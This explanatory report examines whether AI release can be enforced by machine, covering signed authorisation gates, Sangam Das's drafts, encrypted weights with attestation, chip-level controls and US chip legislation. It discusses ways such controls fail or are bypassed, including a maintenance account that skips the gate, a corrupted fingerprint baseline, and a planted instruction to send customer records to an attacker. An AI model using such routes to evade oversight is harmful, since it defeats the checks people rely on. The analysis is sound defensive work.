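# Can authority over AI release be enforced by machine? What developers and governments would have to do

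## What does it mean to enforce an AI release by machine?

A release gate is a technical checkpoint that lets an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or something the model produces, leave its developer's control only if a computer can verify a data record granting permission. The gate is one form of machine-enforced authority, in which a recognised body makes a decision and hardware or software carries it out. An attempt to act without permission therefore fails, like an attempt to walk through a locked turnstile, instead of merely breaking a rule.

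Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them), mostly rely on written rules and on technical controls they run themselves. They write the terms of use, choose which customers can use the most dangerous capabilities, and decide when a model is ready for the public. Usually no outside body has to agree first. In 2026, a proposal to change this circulated widely, largely in response to a single model.

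### Where the question came from

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic described a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and declined to offer it to the general public. In the company's tests the model had autonomously found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (security holes unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model, gives these abilities as the main reason for the decision. A limited set of partners that maintain important software received access, for cybersecurity only, under a programme named Project Glasswing. A footnote adds that the decision did not stem from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rulebook for dangerous capabilities, so the company's own rules had not required it to withhold the model. The advocacy group ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation) called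 the decision responsible but voluntary, and saw little that would reliably compel the next developer to do the same. Nine weeks later Anthropic put a model of the same class, Fable 5, on general release with added safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasted this release with the company's earlier view that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

The paper *Mythos-Class AI and the Governance Crisis* appeared before the end of April on Futurium, a discussion platform of the European Commission. It mainly objects that "restricted access is a policy choice, not a technical safeguard". It proposes a system in which no output takes effect until a separate, protected component has approved it cryptographically, with keys that a government could keep within its own territory. The paper ends with the question of whether the world will go on relying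 on terms of service or build a "machine-level firewall". In a comment dated 23 April, Futurium member Remy Wehrung restated the argument and asked more pointedly whether institutions "are prepared to move from terms of service to machine-enforceable authority".

Although the paper has a Commission web address, it is a user's post and not a Commission position. Anyone interested in Europe's future may join Futurium, the platform that hosts it, according to the site's *FAQ*. The *About* page counted almost 28,000 members in September 2025. The Commission launches the discussion groups, and members create content in them. There is also a commercial interest behind the design. *The Technical Blueprint for EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), which sets out the same components on the research repository Zenodo, describes the architecture as patent-pending. Similar ideas appear in documents that Sangam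 Das, an independent inventor, has submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. One of them, *Secure and Privacy-Preserving AI Interoperability* (Das, 2026), is an individual draft and is not in any of the streams that lead to a published specification. The question is still a serious one, but the proposal has to be judged on its engineering.

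### Four things a developer can release

In this report, releasing something means making it available outside the developer's control. Discussions of "releasing a model" tend to conflate four different objects.

The weights matter most. They are the numbers, set during training, that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, alter it, remove its safeguards and pass it on. If a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, the model is called open-weight, and no one can recall the copies later.

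With hosted access, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can withdraw this access or restrict some capabilities to certain customers. For example, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but give only a limited group of testers its full power.

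A single output, such as an answer, a program or a list of weaknesses in a network, is a smaller object. A gate at this level has to check each request, and an approval can't be undone, since a user who has received working attack code can keep it. The fourth object is an action by an agent, a model that operates software tools on somebody's behalf. It may send a payment or change a medical record. Here the check can sit outside the developer's premises, because some other system has to carry out the action. A bank, for example, can refuse a payment whichever model ordered it. A companion post on Futurium, *A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance*, puts the check at these points of no return, such as when a database stores a change or a transaction settles.

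A developer that hands over a model's weights also hands over every output and action the model can produce, and a checkpoint on the developer's own servers then can't control what the recipient does. Work inside the company falls outside the definition. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, and a gate on release to customers would not have affected that use.

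### One customer under three kinds of control

Suppose a firm that tests hospital networks for weaknesses wants to use GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find exploitable vulnerabilities and develop fixes. OpenAI introduced it on 5 November 2026. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement links to an application form.

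If a contract were the only control, the firm would sign terms that allow it to test networks only with their owners' consent. If an employee then used the model on a network without the owner's consent, the model would still run. OpenAI could close the account or sue, but only if it found out. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) points to many cases in which users regularly break such terms, although companies present them to policymakers as enforceable tools against misuse. California's AI Transparency Act requires certain responsible-use terms to accompany models.

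Access control by the developer works earlier, because it blocks unapproved use instead of only forbidding it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) describes a scheme based on identity and trust, in which automated monitors also look for signs of suspicious activity. Under such a scheme, OpenAI vets the hospital tester and marks its account as approved, and its servers reject requests from accounts without the mark. The contract still applies to approved users, who must follow OpenAI's usage policies. But OpenAI wrote the criteria and judges the applications, and it can relax either when a competitor launches something similar.

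A full release gate would take control of that last step away from the company. The hospital tester would apply to an outside authority (none exists yet) for a permission covering this firm, this model and this kind of work. OpenAI's servers would not open a session without that permission, even if OpenAI had already agreed to the sale.

The three arrangements differ in whether a machine blocks the forbidden act and in who decides what is forbidden. *Mythos-Class AI and the Governance Crisis* tends to merge these two questions. It describes restricted access as mere policy, which is only half right, because a login that rejects strangers is a technical safeguard, though it lacks an independent decision. The paper also objects that output filters act only after the model has generated the harmful text. This objection is weaker still, because the proposed gate also holds back an output that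 already exists inside the system. The gate differs from the other arrangements because it blocks by default and someone other than the model's operator can control it.

The reverse combination, an outside decision with no gate, occurred in June 2026. The US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from distributing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign national, including the company's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic argued that the order's scope left it no choice and switched both models off for everyone, as Fortune (2026) reported. The government had the authority, but Anthropic controlled whether the models ran. Had the company refused, they would have kept running while officials sought a penalty. A permission system that recorded nationality could have blocked foreign nationals alone, provided somebody had first verified every user's nationality.

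### The parts of a gate

The permission the hospital tester needs is an authorisation token, a signed, expiring data record that lists what the authority permits, to whom and under which conditions. The authority holds two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to everyone. It computes the signature from the token and the private key. Anyone can then use the public key to confirm that the signature fits that exact token, but they can't feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key. If the firm changes the token, even by moving the expiry date one day, the check fails.

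The enforcement point is the place in the system where this check happens and where the release goes ahead or stops. In the example it is the server that stands in front of GPT-6 Cyber. Write *K* for the authority's public key, *T* for the token and *S* for the signature. The server then applies one rule:

*open the session if and only if* Verify(*K*, *T*, *S*) = true, *and* today ≤ expiry(*T*), *and* request ∈ scope(*T*)

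The first two tests are arithmetic of a kind that computers do constantly. The last test, whether the request falls within the scope of the permission, is only as good as the description of that scope. A machine can easily check that a request comes from a particular customer and is for a particular model, but it can't easily check that the work is only defensive.

A gate fails closed if it blocks whenever permission is missing, expired or unverifiable. This protects against attackers who cut the gate's connection to the authority to get past it. But when the authority's computers break down, the approved hospital tester loses access to the model in the middle of a job.

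The whole rule depends on the server holding the right public key, *K*. Nothing else in the system checks the key, so anyone able to replace it could sign their own permissions. This makes the key a root of trust. *A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance* compares the gate with HTTPS, the protocol that secures connections to websites, but overstates the case by saying that HTTPS "made trust unnecessary". A browser comes with a list of organisations whose certificates it accepts, so HTTPS moved trust to those organisations. A certificate also identifies a site without showing that its owner is honest, just as a valid token would prove that the authority agreed but not that it was wise to. Commenting on the companion post in June, Wehrung raised the problem of whom to trust, asking whether the root authority should be public or private and who would pay for it. He proposes a blockchain,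 a shared ledger that no single party controls, but somebody would still have to choose the parties and write the rules they apply.

An outside authority also cannot see what OpenAI's servers are running. Remote attestation addresses this problem. A chip computes a short fingerprint of the software loaded on the machine and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The authority then remotely compares this fingerprint with that of the approved gate software. According to *Attestation-Bound Execution Finality for AI Accelerators and Confidential Workloads* (Das, 2026), attestation can provide evidence about hardware, firmware, software and configuration. Evidence that the approved program is running does not show that the program is free of mistakes, let alone that the model behind it is safe. Attestation also adds a second root of trust, the chip maker's key.

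A certifier attests that a model or a gate meets a stated standard. For example, it might test how far GPT-6 Cyber stays within the limits a customer sets, or try to get past the server's check. An accreditor decides who may act as a certifier, much as a national body approves the laboratories that test electrical goods. The authority that signs the tokens can be separate from both, and it may rely on a certifier's report without having the staff to write one.

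### When a gate counts as operational

Working cryptography would not be enough to call such a system operational. Five conditions have to hold together.

Enforcement by machine requires a decision rule that would lead competent people with the same facts to the same answer. Such a rule is hard to write for cyber-capable models. OpenAI gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which may come from an engineer who plans to fix the code or from an attacker. If the rule depends on the user's intent, the gate can only enforce someone's guess about that intent.

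The body that decides whether a model is released also needs the legal power to do so, including the power to refuse. In spring 2026 the White House considered a formal role in vetting new models, and some officials preferred a system that gave the government first access without letting it block a release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. An agency with that mandate could learn a great deal about a model, but the developer would not need its approval to release it.

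Next, it must be impossible for anyone to bypass the enforcement point, including the developer's own administrators. The check must cover every route to the same capability, including older versions of the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that after the June order, some early testers, including the companies Dragos and Cisco, kept their access to Mythos Preview while the newer versions were unavailable and the EU's cybersecurity agency was cut off. Whatever the legal reason, there was more than one route to the same family of models, and some stayed open when others closed.

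The certifier has to be competent enough to find what the developer missed and independent enough to report it without losing income or access. Outside testing already happens. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to external groups, including government organisations, and used their results in its own risk assessment, but the decision remained Anthropic's.

Finally, there has to be a way to correct both mistaken restrictions and mistaken permissions. Anthropic called the June order a misunderstanding, but the government had not published it, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* had to work from the company's description. A gate would have carried out the same order faster and more completely, whether or not it was mistaken, so published reasons and a quick appeal matter more than they do when people can hesitate. Mistaken permissions cannot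 always be undone. OpenAI could close the hospital tester's session within minutes of learning that the token should never have existed, but if the authority had wrongly approved the publication of weights, revoking the approval would not recall them.

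## How would a gate on single outputs and actions work?

The most detailed plan for a gate at this level is in the Futurium papers and in a family of Internet-Drafts by Sangam Das. In *Solving the Cross-Border Paradox*, Das (2026) says he has a patent pending on the framework the papers use, so it makes sense to read the two sets of documents as one design at different stages.

The design splits an AI system into two parts. The compute plane consists of the servers that run the model, which can be anywhere and can include rented hardware that nobody fully trusts. The authority plane is a separate, protected component that holds the signing keys and must approve each output. According to *Mythos-Class AI and the Governance Crisis*, a state that controlled those keys would have a veto over models running abroad, but this claim depends on much besides the gate's design.

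### One software update, step by step

An AI agent at a company that supplies patient-monitoring software might find a fault in the version a hospital uses, write a correction, and prepare to install it on the hospital's server as update 7.3. *Technical Enforcement of the EU AI Act and Global AI Laws* (Das, 2026) gives the nearest example in the drafts, an industrial one in which an agent proposes to open a valve to 80%, although the safety rules allow no more than 35% without an operator's approval. The hospital update would go through the same steps.

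The agent prepares the update on the compute plane. The surrounding software then draws up a candidate act, a record of exactly what is supposed to happen, instead of sending the update. The record would list the operation (install), the target server, the purpose (maintenance), the model that wrote the update, a hash of the update file, the number of the policy now in force, a single-use random number, an expiry time, and the enforcement point where the update will take effect. No system acts on the update at this stage.

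The software then puts the record into one fixed format, so that every computer reads the same sequence of characters, and calculates a digest:

*digest* = Hash(Canonicalise(*candidate act*))

A hash function turns data of any length into a short number, called a digest, and in practice nobody can find a second record with the same digest. If somebody changes the file, the server or the purpose, the digest changes, so an approval for update 7.3 at this hospital can't be used for update 7.4 or at another hospital.

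In the Futurium paper, three more items accompany the request. A session identity shows that the session is legitimate without revealing the user's identity to the model. A jurisdiction token is a signed record of the permitted purpose, the legal territory and the conditions of release. In this case, it permits maintenance of medical software at one European hospital. A logic fingerprint is supposed to show that the model worked in an approved way. The September draft on the AI Act includes much of the same information as fields in the candidate act itself.

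In the first check, a protected component of the authority plane compares the candidate act with the policy. It confirms that the model is still approved, that the policy allows installation for this purpose and on this server, and that any required human approval is present. If any of these conditions fails, it refuses the act. The human approval also refers to the digest, so an engineer approves this particular update and not whatever the agent sends next. Das gives the example of a payment, where approval for €500 can't authorise €5,000. He adds that the model alone should not evaluate a condition meant to guard against its own failure.

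If the update passes, the authority plane signs an authorisation token for that digest and that enforcement point. In *Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026), whoever presents the token must also prove that they hold a separate secret key, so stealing the token would not be enough to use it. The gate records its decision in a receipt. In the Futurium design, the receipt contains only data about the check, not the content of the update.

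The second check happens at the hospital's server, because the update could have changed on the way and so could the circumstances. The server must not simply trust the earlier approval. It calculates the digest again from what has actually arrived and applies a longer version of the rule for opening a session, in which *T* is again the token:

*install if and only if* Verify(*K*, *T*, *S*) = true, *and* digest(*arrived act*) = digest(*T*), *and* server(*T*) = this server, *and* now ≤ expiry(*T*), *and* policy number(*T*) = current policy number, *and* *T* is neither revoked nor already used, *and* the required current conditions hold

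The last term could require that a recent backup exists or that no patient depends on the monitors connected to this server. If every check passes, the server marks the token as used and installs the update in one indivisible operation, so that one approval can't be used for more than one installation.

An authority may need to revoke a permission before it expires. Das describes an authority that issues a permission at 10:00 and revokes it at 10:03, and somebody presents it at 10:04. The revocation has to reach the enforcement point by then. One simple method is to raise the policy number from 204 to 205, so that every token with the old number fails. This is quick, but it also cancels unrelated approvals, and it works only if the new number reaches the hospital. If the connection is down, the gate fails closed and an urgent security correction has to wait.

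In a stronger version, the enforcement point lacks something it needs to complete the act. *A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance* lists decryption keys, signing authority and release tokens as possibilities. For example, the update could arrive encrypted, and the authority plane would supply the key only after the check. Locking a model's weights relies on a similar idea.

These protections don't help if an agent can bypass them. If the software company keeps a remote maintenance account on the hospital's server, for example, an agent with the password could install the update without a token. Das (2026), in *Stopping AI Hallucinations and Unsafe Acts from Becoming Real-World Consequences (DAS Protocols)*, acknowledges this and limits his security claim to effects that pass through the protected boundary. He also lists partly completed acts, such as an installation interrupted by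 a power failure, among the questions that still lack a worked answer.

### What the signatures prove

If the keys are safe and the software is correct, the hospital can use ordinary software to check which key signed the permission and confirm that the permission covers this exact file on this exact server, has not expired, and has not been used before. It can also confirm that a particular engineer's key was used to approve the update.

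The condition about the keys is hard to meet. An attacker who takes over the component that makes the first check can issue approvals that look valid. Das admits that a single such component can't fully defend against being taken over, and recommends requiring several independent ones to agree.

Some facts that look technical also depend on testimony. The jurisdiction token may record that a server is in Germany, but *When Data Leaves Its Originating Jurisdiction, Who Controls It?* (Das, 2026) points out that cryptography doesn't prove physical location. It can only tie the evidence about location to the decision that relied on it.

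The gate can ensure that the update goes to the right hospital, on time and only once, but not that the update is safe. An update with a hidden back door has a digest like any other, and its signature will verify, so the gate will deliver it if the engineer didn't notice the back door.

In the hallucination draft, Das tries to narrow this gap by adding checks on content. The system would compare factual claims with permitted evidence, define the range of acceptable consequences, and simulate the act before releasing it. For the hospital, this might mean installing update 7.3 on a copy of the server to see whether the monitors still work. This test would be sensible even without a gate. But a back door that opens only on a certain date could pass the simulation. The authority plane would then sign a mistaken verdict, and the cryptography would protect that verdict from tampering without correcting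 it.

Payment cards show that issuing a separate permission for each act is feasible at high volume. Under the EMV standard, which Das (2026) cites in *The Missing Protocol Layer for the Agentic Internet*, a card's chip can produce a cryptographic code for one particular transaction. However, the code doesn't show that the shop will deliver the goods.

### The logic fingerprint

Only the logic fingerprint is meant to indicate how the model behaved, and its definition varies between documents. *Mythos-Class AI and the Governance Crisis* describes a check on the path that the model's computation actually took. *A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance* describes a check on whether the logic belongs to an "approved behavioral class". *Solving the Cross-Border Paradox* compares the fingerprint to a file checksum but warns that the comparison is inexact. An FAQ published on Futurium in March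 2026 says the system can compute the fingerprint once, at registration or deployment, and reuse it for millions of outputs.

These descriptions require different machines. A checksum of the model's weights and code is easy to build, and it would reveal if somebody had replaced the approved model. But the same weights can produce either a sound update or one with a back door, depending on the instructions the model receives, and the checksum would be identical in both cases.

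A fingerprint of behaviour would have to tell the two apart. Somebody would need to specify what to measure (such as the model's internal activity or the sequence of tools it uses), how to reduce the measurements to a value, and how far that value may deviate from the approved one. The definitions include no such procedure. In Das's data format, the fingerprint is only a text identifier, with no method for calculating it.

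An exact match also seems unworkable, because a model's internal activity varies with every task and a gate that demanded identical behaviour would reject nearly everything. If the gate accepted similar behaviour, the fingerprint would become a statistical classifier, and somebody would have to measure its errors. The Futurium FAQ promises both "deterministic validation" and a fingerprint that will catch models that change their behaviour, but it doesn't explain how one test can do both.

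By September, Das was claiming less for the fingerprint. The hallucination draft treats a match as evidence about the process but not as authority to act. It also describes how an attacker could corrupt the procedure that sets the approved baseline, so that a malicious model would match. The fingerprint can be built as a checksum, but there is still no specification for using it to test behaviour. The rest of the gate can work without the fingerprint.

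### Drafts and test code

Das's drafts are Internet-Drafts, not adopted standards. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, and it lapses after six months unless the author renews or replaces it. Each one carries a standard notice that it is inappropriate to cite it except as "work in progress". In the draft on the missing protocol layer, Das is still asking the IETF community whether the gap he describes is real and whether existing work already covers it.

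Das has published code for the basic sequence. The program for the AI Act draft uses invented data, such as a customer's question about an order. Another, for the hallucination draft, passes all 74 of its tests, but it emulates the gate in software and involves no real AI model, security hardware or outside system. The code for *Computation Is Not Authority* passes 58 tests, which centre on an agent that tries to refund $50 under a $500 limit. Many of these tests change something after approval, such as the destination or the tool, to confirm that the gate refuses. The programs are decent evidence that the rules fit together, but they don't show that the gate would withstand a skilled attacker or that anybody could install it at the scale of a frontier developer.

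The tests suggest that speed is a minor obstacle. In the hallucination draft, the complete local sequence took 0.45 milliseconds on average, excluding network delays, security hardware and any realistic simulation of consequences. Storage needs are also small, although the Futurium FAQ miscalculates them. It assumes 10 to 50 million important actions a day, with a receipt of 200 to 300 bytes for each, and arrives at no more than 1.6 terabytes a year. The correct maximum is about 5.5 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive.

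There appears to be no independent implementation or technical review of Das's design, although comments on the IETF's mailing lists would be easy to miss. The closest thing to outside support is a separate US patent document, *Operational permit-receipt gate (ORPRG)*, which goes back to a provisional application of February 2026. It describes a very similar gate, with a signed permit for a particular act, an expiry time, a policy number, revocation, and refusal by default. This suggests that the arrangement is a fairly natural way to combine existing tools, and Das himself writes that the parts are already known. A company adopting such a gate may therefore have to deal with more than one patent holder. The code for the hallucination draft is free only for non-commercial use.

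### False alarms at a billion acts a day

Suppose AI systems perform 1 billion acts a day and one in a million is harmful. A content check at the gate catches 99% of the harmful acts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. These figures are illustrative, but a check this accurate would be good by most standards.

| | Acts per day | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
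| Harmless | 999,999,000 | 999,999 | 998,999,001 |

The gate stops 990 harmful acts, misses 10, and blocks about 1 million harmless ones. Only about one in a thousand blocked acts is harmful, because harmless acts are so much more common. Reviewing each blocked act for five minutes would take more than 10,000 people working eight-hour shifts. These reviewers would soon learn that approving everything is nearly always correct. In *Computation Is Not Authority*, Das observes that a human who approves 93% of permission prompts isn't authorising each act in any real sense, and these reviewers would have reason to approve 99.9%. For even half of the blocked acts to be harmful, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million.

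To handle scale, the FAQ proposes validating a whole class of similar actions at once. This saves computing time but doesn't check the content of each action. If the agent sends a thousand updates of the same class and one has a back door, approval of the class doesn't show whether that update is safe.

Das's better reply, in the September drafts, is to check far fewer acts. *Mythos-Class AI and the Governance Crisis* promised a veto over "every single token", the word fragments from which a model builds its text. In the sovereignty draft, Das drops this and asks for permission only for each protected effect, partly because approving every fragment remotely would be too slow. A company might begin by checking only large payments, bulk data exports and commands to safety equipment.

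If there are 10 million important actions a day, the FAQ's lower figure, and we generously assume that all 1,000 harmful acts are among them, the same content check would still stop 990 harmful acts but would wrongly block only about 10,000 harmless ones. One blocked act in eleven would be harmful, and some 115 reviewers could review all the blocked acts.

The other half of the reply is to replace the content check with fixed rules wherever possible. Das describes an agent that reads a document containing a hidden instruction to send all customer records to an attacker. A gate can block the transfer without recognising the trick, because the attacker's address is not on the list of permitted recipients. For the hospital, the rules might require that an update come from the usual supplier, have the approval of two named engineers, and have already run on a test server. Enforcement by machine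 needs rules like these, which competent people would apply in the same way.

This is a convincing case for a gate on certain actions. Fixed rules still have drawbacks. For example, they can delay an emergency correction until morning because the second engineer is asleep. They also stop only acts outside the permitted limits, so a back door in a properly approved update gets through. And a plan can cause harm even when each step is within the limits, which Das lists as an open problem for both single agents and cooperating agents.

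The narrower gate also fails to address much of what prompted the proposal. Under the hallucination draft, text that a system only displays to the user who asked for it is not a candidate act, so it never reaches the gate. But a model like Mythos Preview is dangerous partly because of what it can write. A user could ask for working attack code, copy it from the screen and run it on a machine that has no gate. The ORPRG patent document does count the delivery of text to a user as an external effect, but a gate that covered such text would have to judge the content of every answer, which would bring back the million false alarms a day.

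## How could model weights be locked until release is authorised, and who would hold the keys?

A gate on outputs is hard to apply to text that a user only reads on a screen, and a gate on a developer's servers can't control a copy of the weights on somebody else's machine. Locking the weights is blunter but covers both cases, because a locked model can't produce any text. The developer would encrypt the weights, and an authority would have some control over the key needed to decrypt them.

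Suppose a group of hospitals wants to run a frontier model in its own data centre because patient records must stay on the premises. The developer is willing to sell but doesn't want the hospitals, or anyone who breaks into their computers, to be able to copy the weights. An authority has approved the arrangement for 90 days. Most of the engineering this requires already exists, because companies want to hide their models from the owners of the machines that run them.

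### From an encrypted file to a running model

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, describes the chain in detail. Pattern Labs is a security company that works with AI developers and governments.

The developer first encrypts the weights with a data key, a long random number. It then encrypts the data key with a second key, which stays inside a key service. This service protects keys and uses them only under fixed rules. The encrypted weights can then sit in ordinary cloud storage or on the hospitals' own disks, because a thief who copies them can't use them without the data key.

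On the hospitals' machine, a small program called a loader starts inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the operating system. Debugging tools don't work there. During start-up, a security chip produces the attestation, its signed fingerprint of the machine's software. The loader generates a new pair of keys and puts the public one into the attestation, so only this loader can read the reply.

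The key service compares the attestation with the software it has been told to trust. In the published design a match is enough, and the service sends the data key. A release gate would also demand a release record, an authorisation token in which the authority names the model, the place and the expiry date. If *A* is the attestation, *R* the release record, *S* its signature and *K* the authority's public key, the rule becomes:

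*send the data key if and only if* *A* is genuine, *and* software(*A*) = approved loader, *and* Verify(*K*, *R*, *S*) = true, *and* model(*R*) = the model this key unlocks, *and* place(*R*) = this data centre, *and* today ≤ expiry(*R*)

The service encrypts the data key so that only the loader can read it. The loader then decrypts the weights inside the protected memory and starts the model. The hospitals' staff can ask the model questions without seeing the weights.

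Checking for a signed record requires only a small change to the software. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain, a key service already grants access based on authorisation under a policy rather than knowledge of the key, and the signed record is one more condition in that policy. Deciding who may edit the policy is harder.

The formula alone doesn't enforce expiry. The record goes out of date after 90 days, but the loader already has the data key, so a model that is running would keep running. The loader therefore has to erase the key and the decrypted weights after a short time, perhaps a day, unless the key service renews them. It can't rely on the hospitals' clock, because their staff could turn it back. Daily renewal lets the authority recall the model, but a long outage of the key service would leave every hospital in the group without it.

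Somebody also has to verify that the approved loader does only what it is supposed to do, because it must be able to decrypt the weights and could leak them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to read the source code. They also suggest a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source code and compares the results. If the developer alone built the loader, the authority couldn't rule out a hidden function. The same loader can serve many models, so the authority would not have to repeat this work for every release.

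A frontier model also needs AI accelerators, usually graphics processors (GPUs), which are physically separate from the main processor. According to Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU that could extend the protection to its own memory. If a chip lacks this feature, the loader has to send it the weights unencrypted, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "not airtight". They also do not address the connections between accelerators, although the largest models run on many at once.

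### Rules built into the chip

These locks work only if the developer chooses to encrypt its weights. Rules built into the chip could bind whoever owns the hardware, whatever the developer did. The think tank CNAS (2024) introduced this idea as "on-chip governance mechanisms", which would let a government put export rules into secure hardware and change them with a software update.

Offline licensing is the simplest version. A chip works at full speed only while it holds a valid licence with an authority's signature. The licence can arrive on a memory stick, so the chip needs no internet connection. It can also count operations instead of days, which avoids the problem with the clock. For a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a licence for 30 days of continuous work would cover:

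10¹⁵ × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹ operations

The same licence would last 60 days at half load. But a licensed chip would run a stolen model as readily as an approved one, because the licence covers the chip and not the model. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* therefore proposes offline licensing to enforce export restrictions, together with selling chips in fixed sets to hinder the training of large models.

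Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would come closer to a release gate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a version in which a tamper-proof box holds the AI chip and a small supervisor processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. Trying to open the box should permanently disable the chip. The supervisor is programmable, so the authorities could change the rules without replacing the hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that outsiders should be able to audit the design, and that developers should be able to prove facts about their computing without revealing trade secrets.

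A FlexHEG chip could, in principle, require a release record before running a model, but it would still have to identify the model. If the authority listed forbidden weights by their digests, an owner could alter one number in the file so that its digest no longer matched the list. The chip would therefore have to block everything except approved models, and even a university that had trained a small model for its own research would then need a signature. Exempting models below a size limit seems a likely compromise, though somebody would have to stop people from evading the limit by splitting a large job into small ones.

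Location verification answers a narrower question. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back at once. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

*distance* ≤ 300 km × *round-trip time in milliseconds* / 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server, as long as the chip's signing key hasn't left it. A slow network can make the chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. A release record could then include stronger evidence than testimony of where the hospitals' machines are, though not of what they are running.

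### What a buyer could get today

Companies already sell much of the technology needed to keep model weights encrypted until a key is released. Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure and the Chinese company Tencent offer virtual machines with protected memory, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes almost exactly the hospitals' case, in which the model stays encrypted until the hardware and software pass attestation and a key-release service then hands over the key. The AI developer Cohere uses remote attestation in its Model Vault Encrypted product, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*. These arrangements protect customers' data and companies' models, but none requires a release record from an outside authority.

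Anthropic's own version was still at the research stage when the company described it in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which accompanied the 2025 report. Anthropic was working on a loader that accepts only programs signed by an internal server. The signature is supposed to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code. Anthropic also suggested it might require a safety classifier's signature before the model runs. That resembles a release record, except that the signature would come from Anthropic's own software. The company said it was too soon to predict what features would result.

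FlexHEG and secure offline licensing are still designs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls FlexHEG modules "conceptual" and recommends pursuing offline licensing separately in the meantime. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first part of the main study, lists technical difficulty among the limitations and has an appendix on feasibility problems with the original vision. Location checks are further along. According to the rebuilding.tech proposal, they could use functions already on advanced chips, whereas other mechanisms may need years of research. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which has a co-author from the research organisation RAND, says location checks could also help honest buyers prove that they had not passed their chips on.

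### The Chip Security Act

Location is also the part that has come closest to becoming American law. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop advanced AI chips from being smuggled to China. By July 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a version, and *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that the Senate's annual defence bill would include the measure. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a set of chip bills on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026).

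On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill would require businesses to track their chips. *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions amid Nvidia probe* (Hindustan Times, 2026) identifies the Chip Security Act as one source of the language. The House had not yet voted on the bill.

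The duty may be lighter than the word "track" suggests. In June, Huizenga (2026) offered the House a version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, that would give the Commerce Department a year to require security mechanisms on exported AI chips. The mechanism could be a location check of the kind described above, a periodic inspection, or a statement from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for. Huizenga's text does not direct the department to require a kill switch, or any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, and it exempts chips inside the United States. A gate on American developers would need the power to stop computations in American data centres, which these clauses largely leave out. The December wording may differ.

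A less prominent part of the amendment could matter more for a release gate. The department would have to study ways of preventing tampering and unauthorised use, and estimate the cost of defeating those protections on a large scale. Anyone designing a gate would want these estimates. But the first study would not be due until two years after the law took effect, and the department would then have up to two more years to require anything new.

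*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises these long deadlines and the reliance on "periodic" inspections, which could give a smuggler time to move the chips. Rehman claims no legal experience, but the point about inspections is sound.

The feasibility of the location checks is disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia staff had privately assured him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on his account. It already sells a tool for monitoring chips across data centres, which could indicate the country they are in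 but would not be enough to catch an owner who is trying to hide them.

### Who would hold the keys

The systems companies can buy now leave custody of the weights with the developer. In NVIDIA's reference design, the model's provider keeps exclusive control of the weights even when they run on a customer's premises. This protects the developer from customers such as hospitals, but it gives nobody the power to veto a release the developer chooses to sign.

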